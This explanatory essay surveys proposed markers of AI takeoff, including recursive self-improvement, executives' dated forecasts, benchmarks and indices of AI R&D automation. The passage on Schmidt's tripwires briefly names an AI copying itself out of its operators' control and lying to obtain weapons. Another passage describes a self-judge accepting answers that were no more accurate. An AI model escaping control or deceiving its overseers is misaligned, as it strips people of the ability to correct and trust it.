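# How to tell when AI has crossed a takeoff threshold: self-improvement, persistent agents and research mathematics as markers

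## What takeoff means and what a marker has to do

Takeoff is the transition from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. The word also refers to the speed of that transition, as in "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff". Many researchers and executives expect AI progress to speed up sharply at some point because AI systems will do the work of improving AI. They disagree about when this will happen, whether it has already begun, and what evidence would settle the question. A marker is an observable sign, such as a test score or a rate of progress, that someone proposes as evidence of takeoff. A threshold is a level of a marker at which, according to whoever sets it, the situation has changed or action is due.

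Talk of a threshold goes back to the middle of the twentieth century. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes two early versions. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to start as soon as programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, and wrote of this threshold that "once it is crossed the world will not be the same". John von Neumann thought there was a critical size in terms of complexity, above which machines could build successors more complex than themselves and below which they would build worse ones.

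### Good's argument

Most later writers start from an argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

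In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good passes over quickly. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

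The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers grants for simplicity while noting that others might not. It also assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a decision to stop, and that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. This last assumption matters most, because self-improvement can also peter out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

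Good's argument also doesn't specify how fast the improvement would happen. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which the designers think faster because they run on faster hardware. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physics allowed it. An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

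### Bostrom's crossover point

Good's threshold is a level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed one that depends on who does the work. He called it the crossover: the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by what others do to it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out the simple model behind the idea:

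rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power, the effort that goes into making it smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Crossover is the point at which the system takes over from people in supplying most of that effort. After that, optimisation power grows as the system becomes more capable.

The guide uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes web search 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching the web, so they save 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too small to notice. If Google's products ran its employees' whole lives, and all improved by 10% at once, the staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached crossover.

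Crossover does not determine the pace either. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the system's own contribution, a system past crossover improves no faster than before, so whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research effort. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes to days, and he thought the slow kind least likely. The guide questions this view because, although money and attention may well pour into AI as it nears human level, plenty of projects attract both without ever producing most of their own inputs. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

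### Terms that come apart

For judging markers, the most useful definition of an intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI's work on AI makes each round of improvement arrive faster than the last. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) require AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less, though they admit in a note that a precise definition is "tricky". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the consequences for technology in general, a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. These are different events, and Chan and his co-authors allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

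Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving the process that produces better AI. Writers disagree about how much AI has to do before the name applies. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. His examples of AI helping to build AI, listed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), go back to 2016. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". This stronger condition is "full" RSI. Yampolskiy instead requires that the system get "better at getting better", however much help it has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, rather than inside one program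 that rewrites itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

Two other terms describe results, regardless of the process that led to them. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Chalmers sets the bar much higher, at a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

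AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, fits one definition of takeoff but not the others. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that it used no human games, played against itself millions of times, and within days could beat earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. It meets Bostrom's crossover condition, read literally, because its improvement came mainly from its own play. But it could only play Go, and it did not transform any economy. People had written its learning procedure, which did not change during training, so its ability to learn did not improve.

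### Three kinds of marker

Some markers measure what a system can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to 100%, and it can't measure further progress after that. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench went from low single digits to saturation in two years. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number, so that progress can still be tracked after individual benchmarks saturate. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic keeps its own. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%.

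Other markers concern how fast systems improve. They come closer to what "takeoff" means, but they depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nothing about the programs determines which description is right, and the same problem affects any index of general capability. Even on an agreed scale, an observer needs time to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats this problem mathematically.

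The remaining markers are changes in the world: how AI researchers spend their days, how many of them companies employ, and how fast the economy grows. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes a slow takeoff in which economic output grows by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further. Some people define takeoff in terms of economic growth and defend growth as a marker.

A leading marker moves before the event and a lagging one moves after it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research. These tests can give early warning, but they can also give false alarms, because it is unclear how far a benchmark score translates into productivity at work. World markers lag. If the marker is a century of progress in a decade, nobody can confirm it until the decade is over.

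### Four tests for a marker

A marker is more reliable when outsiders can observe it, someone stated it in advance, a system is unlikely to meet it by accident or because developers trained for it, and an argument links it to takeoff.

Takeoff is hard to observe from outside. Companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research before anyone else noticed. Chan, Winter and colleagues stress that much of the relevant data therefore exists only inside these companies. Anyone can check a published proof, but outsiders can rely on a staff survey only as far as they trust the company that ran it. When METR estimated in November 2026 how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026) recounts this episode in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,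 a critique of the whole idea of RSI.

A marker should be chosen in advance because people keep changing what they mean by general intelligence as machines master new skills, and a marker picked afterwards can support any conclusion. A 1960 prediction by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues failed, but it is a model of how to state one. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. There must also be a test that can measure whether the marker has been reached. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant suggested watching for a time horizon of forty hours, a date one could "put on a calendar". By August 2026 the longest tasks in METR's set took people sixteen hours, and METR said that it could not estimate horizons beyond that.

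A system can also meet a marker for the wrong reason. Salvaggio's main example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best on tasks a computer can grade, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting skills are real, but they don't imply that skills nobody can grade automatically have improved as much. The grader may also be wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a self-training experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. A good result may also be luck, and only 22% of the 90 studies of self-improving systems they examined evaluated two or more reruns of the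 whole improvement process.

Impressive results most often fail as markers because they lack a link to takeoff. Good's argument is about the process of improvement, and a better system does not show that this process has got better. Chen and his co-authors describe an experiment that would show it, called a swap test. Researchers take the earlier and later versions of whatever does the improving, give both the same starting system and budget, and compare what each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 4 made such a comparison. Ord raises a similar difficulty about time horizons. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

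The demands for visibility and relevance often conflict. Public benchmarks are easy to see, but Anthropic says they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Because no single measure avoids this problem, Chan, Padarath and their co-authors propose tracking several at once, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

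## The milestones executives and researchers named in advance

Several people who run or advise the leading AI companies have said publicly what they expect to see as takeoff approaches, often with dates. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011 and now advises governments on AI, has given the fullest account. He describes a "San Francisco consensus", the expectations shared by the people he knows who build AI there, and adds his own opinion of it. Most of his account comes from talks and interviews, and the details vary between them.

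### Schmidt's San Francisco consensus

At a summit in Washington on 10 April 2025, Schmidt said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which Straight Arrow News reported under the headline *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. According to a transcription of the talk, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, he also predicted AI mathematicians on a par with the best graduate students within the same year. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, artist or politician, in three to five years. He predicted superintelligence, meaning computers smarter than all humans put together, within six years.

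The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025) is the transcript of a July podcast in which he explained why AI advances first in programming and mathematics. Both have small vocabularies compared with human language. Both are also "scale free", meaning a system can keep practising with only more electricity, without sensors or outside data. He expects progress in them to speed up physics, chemistry and biology, which depend on both. But success in these two, as in other skills that a computer can grade, is little evidence of ability in other areas.

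The next milestone is agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Schmidt summed them up as "language in, memory in, language out" at the RAISE Summit in Paris on 9 July 2025. In his example of building a house, one agent finds the land, another works out the rules, others design the building and choose the contractor, and a last one sues the contractor when the house doesn't work. The agents need memory because each has to know what the others have done. The RAISE Summit organisers' summary, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, likewise says that language plus memory gives workflows that run by themselves. In the July podcast, Schmidt went further and said many people believed that planning combined with "very deep memories" would be enough for human-level intelligence.

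This kind of memory is a record that an agent can consult. In a conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which Moonshots (2025) released that November, Schmidt described a harder requirement, that an AI system build on its own results as a mathematician uses one proof as the basis for the next. He said that systems that reason at length about a problem could not quickly feed what they had worked out back into themselves, although approximations existed. An agent with perfect notes would fit his Paris description but not meet this requirement.

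Schmidt groups language, agents and reasoning because he thinks that together they amount to what people do. At the Harvard Kennedy School on 1 December 2025 he listed the three and asked, "isn't that what we do?" He said the consensus is that "at some point that stuff comes together" and produces recursive self-improvement. The Sociable's *'I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit'* (2025) quotes the passage. The comparison with people does not explain why the combination would start to improve itself, since people have all three abilities and improve slowly.

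In March 2026 he described a mechanism, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). If a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent, it can run as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. AI research has clear measures of success, so the copies can tell when they have made progress, and already rapid improvement becomes much faster. He said people in San Francisco expected this within two to three years. The argument assumes that each copy can do a researcher's job and that a shortage of researchers is what holds progress back. In Davos two months earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cast some doubt on the second assumption. In a session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and gave chip manufacturing and model training time as examples.

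### A milestone that moved

The last step in Schmidt's sequence is a system that learns without being told to. He calls this recursive self-improvement, but he has used the term for different things. In April 2025 he said computers were writing 10 to 20% of the code in research programmes at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "that's called recursive self improvement". In July he said AI had already achieved recursive self-improvement "within limited functions". In December he told his Harvard audience, "This is not true today," because people still had to tell a data centre to learn. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, Brown and Rudavsky also quote him as saying that many people expected AI mathematicians "in the next year".

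He gave his strictest definition in March 2026, when he said real recursive self-improvement would be a system that could act on the instruction "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned." He added, "That query doesn't work yet." He had spent the previous week reviewing the research and had found laboratory tests that worked in limited cases, more or less as demonstrations, and scientists who disagreed about the right approach. AI had already met the definition he used in April 2025 before he spoke, but eleven months later it still had not met this stricter one.

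The practical difference is who sets the goal. Schmidt described a programmer who writes a specification and a test of success, starts the system at seven in the evening and goes to bed. The system works alone and finishes by four in the morning, but the programmer set its goal.

Schmidt has reservations about the consensus. In Paris he said that its members agreed, but that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". He tends to double its timelines, giving six years instead of three in Paris and, at Harvard, four instead of two for self-directed learning. *The San Francisco Consensus*, his essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), notes that many people in Silicon Valley were too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s and that some leading thinkers doubt that language models can lead to AGI at all. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes its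 three premises: larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, superintelligence may be two to five years away, and the benefits will be unprecedented. None of these premises mentions agents, memory or mathematics, so anyone testing the consensus has to choose which version to test.

Schmidt has also treated self-directed learning as a reason to stop. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes an earlier Harvard talk: "As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay." By December 2024, he was saying that once a system did, people should "seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). A year later he said somebody would have to declare that things had gone too far, but that nobody had agreed where that point was.

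In the July 2025 podcast he did name some tripwires: a system that comes up with its own objectives and questions, one that tries to copy itself out of its operators' control, and one that seeks access to weapons and lies to get it. Attempts to escape or to get weapons would be signs of danger but not of takeoff, because a system could do either without improving any faster.

### Clark's test: a better version of itself

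Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a narrower milestone in May 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so "completely autonomously". A few days earlier, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had put the probability at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027, and he did not expect it in 2026.

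Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They rarely come up with ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He points to a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

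Another of his examples, PostTrainBench, comes closer to the milestone. It tests how well AI systems can train small, openly available models to do better on a set of tests. Models trained by the best systems scored 25 to 28%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Building a successor at the frontier would be far more expensive and complicated. Clark also thought it would take some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in any major way, so he gave 2027 only half the probability.

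His wording leaves room for disagreement about what would meet the milestone. Early in the essay, he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, which someone might claim without any system having done it. Near the end, he describes a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". Later that month, Clark (2026) wrote in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* of a system that "may be smart enough to develop its own successor". A model that reran its makers' training recipe on a larger computer would have trained a successor without inventing anything. Anthropic's stricter condition for full self-improvement excludes this case because it also requires the system to design the successor.

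Clark, unusually, says what he would conclude if he were wrong. He writes that if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, the failure will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent the way forward. A single miss would not refute a 60% forecast, so this commitment makes the forecast much more informative. He also expected that within a year or two a model below the frontier would train its successor from start to finish, a smaller demonstration that would be cheap enough for outsiders to repeat.

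### Altman's "larval" self-improvement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) that "the takeoff has started". His evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that researchers could use it to build better AI. He called this use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", conceding that it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without human involvement.

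Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports that some readers accused Altman of hype. Kahn thought Altman might be right, and cited an experiment by the researcher Jeff Clune and the company Sakana AI. Their "Darwin Gödel Machine" is a coding agent that reads the logs of its own performance on the SWE-bench test, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and takes the test again. Over 80 generations, its score rose from 20% to 50%. This is closer to an AI rewriting its own code than anything Altman mentioned. But the agent rewrote the program around a language model, not the model itself, so a system can literally rewrite its own code without getting any better at building models.

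Altman also made some dated forecasts. He said systems that can work out "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He raised the possibility of doing ten years' worth of research in a year or a month, which would be a real measure of takeoff, but he gave no date for it. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If that is right, people living through takeoff would never notice crossing a threshold, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove his claim that takeoff had started.

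Other claims of this kind are even vaguer. Days after Altman's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted in prinz, 2026, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*). By early 2026, Elon Musk was saying the singularity had already begun.

### What they thought was still missing

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei guessed that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. He found it hard to see how the self-improvement loop could take more than a few years to close. He was bolder in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation (quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay).

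Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their results can be verified, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction. He also thought that AI could solve existing problems, but that coming up with the question or hypothesis was much harder, and that there might be "one or two missing ingredients". In his view, it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it.

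Schmidt had come to a similar view in his conversation with Li. He said that developers train systems towards fixed objectives, while creative work involves changing the objective along the way, and that superintelligence would probably need another algorithmic breakthrough. Each suggested a historical test. Li would give an AI all the available data on the movements of the stars and see whether it could deduce Newton's laws. Schmidt would give it everything known in 1902 and see whether it could invent relativity. Both said that AI at the time of their conversation would fail. One strength of these tests is that a system is unlikely to pass by accident, as long as no later physics has leaked into its training data.

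AI could fail these tests and still reach takeoff. Clark agreed in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he thought it could advance itself without them, only more slowly. Hassabis left open whether it could. Their disagreement is mainly about AI research itself, and whether it can keep advancing through routine engineering or will eventually need someone to ask a new question.

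### Which statements could fail

The deadline for Schmidt's forecast about programmers has passed, and whether it came true depends on what "replaced" means. In May 2026 Clark wrote that most people he met at the leading companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. Schmidt was roughly right, at least in those circles, if he meant that AI would write the code. But those people still had jobs, and he was wrong if he meant that most programmers would lose theirs. He had also said in March that the very best programmers would become more valuable.

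AI mathematicians are the easiest of these milestones for outsiders to observe, although Schmidt's standard for them varied. In April 2025 he meant the best graduate students, in July "world class" mathematicians, and in December he set no level. Mathematics is also the milestone least closely linked to takeoff. Self-directed learning and Clark's test are the most closely linked, but they are the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic has promised to release more detail about how much AI speeds up its work.

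Altman's claim that takeoff has started, Zuckerberg's "glimpses" and Schmidt's description of 2026 as "the year of agents" are too vague to be proven wrong. Altman's prediction of "novel insights" has a date but no standard for novelty. OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, as Clark quotes it, has a deadline but no description of what the intern must be able to do. Amodei's forecast about software engineers is easier to test, although "most, maybe all" covers a wide range. A more precise version is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

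| Who and when | Marker | Date forecast | How one would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI replaces most programmers | April 2026 | Count programming jobs, or measure how much code people still write |
| Schmidt, 2025 | AI mathematicians | April 2026 (graduate level); July 2026 (world class) | Set unpublished problems and have mathematicians judge the proofs |
| Schmidt, December 2025 | AI learns without being told to | About 2029; the consensus said 2027 | See whether a system chooses what to learn and then gets better at it |
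| Altman, June 2025 | AI works out novel insights | 2026 | Experts would first have to agree on what counts as novel |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's job | July 2026 to January 2027 | Give it whole projects and record every time a person steps in |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Use many tests, including whether scientists take up questions it poses |
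| Clark, May 2026 | AI makes a better version of itself alone | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 | Look for human decisions in the training records and test both versions |

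## Degrees of self-improvement, from coding help to AI that builds its successor

AI self-improvement ranges from a chatbot that fixes a researcher's broken script to a hypothetical AI that builds a better version of itself without any help. Systems in 2026 fell somewhere in between. Where a system falls depends on which parts of AI research it does and how closely people supervise it.

### The steps of the loop

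Most improvements to a model go through roughly the same steps. Someone chooses a problem, such as a model's tendency to lose track of long documents, and proposes a solution. Someone then writes the code, runs the experiment and judges whether the result is real and useful. Finally, someone decides whether to include the change in the next full-sized model, which is expensive to train. The new model then helps with the next round of improvements.

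Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists by speeding up parts of a task, while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At level 4, AI leads by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI works alone, with little or no human involvement.

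| Step | AI assists | AI leads | AI works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Summarises earlier work for the person choosing | Drafts a research plan that a person edits and approves | Sets the plan and changes it as results come in |
| Propose an idea | Suggests variations on a researcher's idea | Designs experiments to answer a question that a person has set | Forms and drops hypotheses without prompting |
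| Write the code | Completes functions and fixes errors | Builds a whole change from a short request, for a person to review | Writes, reviews and merges code that nobody reads |
| Run the experiment | Points out odd readings | Starts, watches and repairs runs, with a person on call | Runs the experiments and the computers they need |
| Judge the result | Makes charts and drafts a summary | Reaches a conclusion that a person checks | Decides what to believe and what to test next |
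| Decide what enters the next model | Collects the evidence on each change | Recommends changes for a person to sign off | Commits the company's computers to a training run |

By late 2026, AI had gone furthest in the middle of the loop. Anthropic reported that, as of May, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Many staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about as good. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

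AI was also taking over much of the work of keeping experiments running. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Still, over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. On Epoch's scale this is closer to leading than to working alone.

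AI's ability to come up with its own ideas depends heavily on having a score to aim at. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The resulting method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of who had the better ideas.

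Agents did much worse in a study, described by Salvaggio, that gave them no such score. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents tackled the questions without seeing the papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. The researchers concluded that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", meaning that they can't choose hypotheses by making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score.

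Evidence on smaller judgements is more favourable to AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's answer or the researcher's choice was better. It picked the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. These figures show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

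Even where people are still responsible for judging results, they may struggle to do it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Staff had started to build tools for monitoring agents instead. A company could therefore move, without deciding to, from having AI lead the work to having it work alone, because nobody has time to check what they approve.

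People still decided what to research and what to do with the results. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When it sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the total. That measure probably understates AI's influence, since a research decision can be one sentence long and the resulting code can run to thousands of lines. But it is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals.

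### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to summarize these degrees of self-improvement in a single number. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that the first measure was 26%. It had reportedly been under 1% in February.

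If "leads" means the same here as on Epoch's scale, people still supervise and approve the work in that 26%. The number also depends on how tasks are counted. Suppose a project has a hundred coding tasks and one decision about what to build. An AI that leads all the coding leads 99% of the tasks, but the project can't start until somebody makes the decision. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them could instead understate AI's role. As OpenAI points out, the work that is hardest to automate takes up more and more of researchers' time as AI does the rest, so AI's share could stay low even while it transformed the rest of the work.

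The jump since February may also make AI's progress look more sudden than it was, because the index counts only the tasks above a cut-off. If AI improves steadily at many tasks rated just below "leads", they can all cross that line within a few months, and the index will rise sharply. The ratings of the individual tasks would show whether this happened. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

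An index based on today's jobs could also miss the event it is meant to detect. Epoch notes that human researchers write memos summarising their findings, but AI systems may not need to if they can communicate in other ways. They might even make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines levels of AI automation by asking whether a company would rather give up the AI or human workers, instead of by counting tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. Similarly, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose to do all its research over the world's best human researchers working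 without AI.

The group's third milestone compares abilities instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as one "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Unlike a TED-AI, an SAR might be hopeless at law or medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with an SAR to reach TED-AI quickly by using the SAR to build better AI. This is a prediction about the returns to research and doesn't follow from the definitions.

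The AC test compares two hypothetical versions of the same company. One keeps its engineers and bans AI from coding, and the other keeps the AI and has no engineers. The company has an AC if the second version would do better. An AI that writes 80% of the code could still fail, because the remaining 20% might include the parts that everything else depends on. The test accounts for this without requiring anyone to list or weigh the tasks.

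The test is about a hypothetical choice, so a company could have an AC and still keep all its engineers, as long as they added more value than they cost. It could also dismiss half its engineers long before it had an AC, if AI made the other half productive enough. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a company has an AC.

Companies are unlikely to run this experiment, so outsiders would have to rely on what managers believe they would choose. The choice also changes as people come to depend on AI. One Anthropic employee said they had last written any code about five months earlier. Engineers who are out of practice would struggle to work on an AI-written codebase without AI, and a company might prefer to keep the AI partly for that reason. The company could then cross the AC threshold even if its AI had not changed.

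Nobody can observe the choice, so forecasters have to tie AC to something measurable. They first used time horizons, but Lifland and his co-authors concede that it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to AC. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the group preferred labour uplift in coding, meaning how many times more work engineers do with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that AC corresponds to an uplift of about 20, while the group's full model gives 32. He estimated the current uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. The current uplift, the doubling time and the uplift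 needed for AC are all rough estimates.

SAR would be even harder to recognise from outside. People find out fairly soon whether code works, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear, and companies keep their best ideas secret. This secrecy limits even invited evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its most informative evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

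### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI describes its goals as job titles. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman said on an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI aims to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information attributes a more exact date for the second goal, March 2028, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

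On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". By "intern" it meant a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system writes the code, runs the experiment and may design parts of it. This standard is modest in one respect, because people still choose the problem, define the task and decide what to do with the answer.

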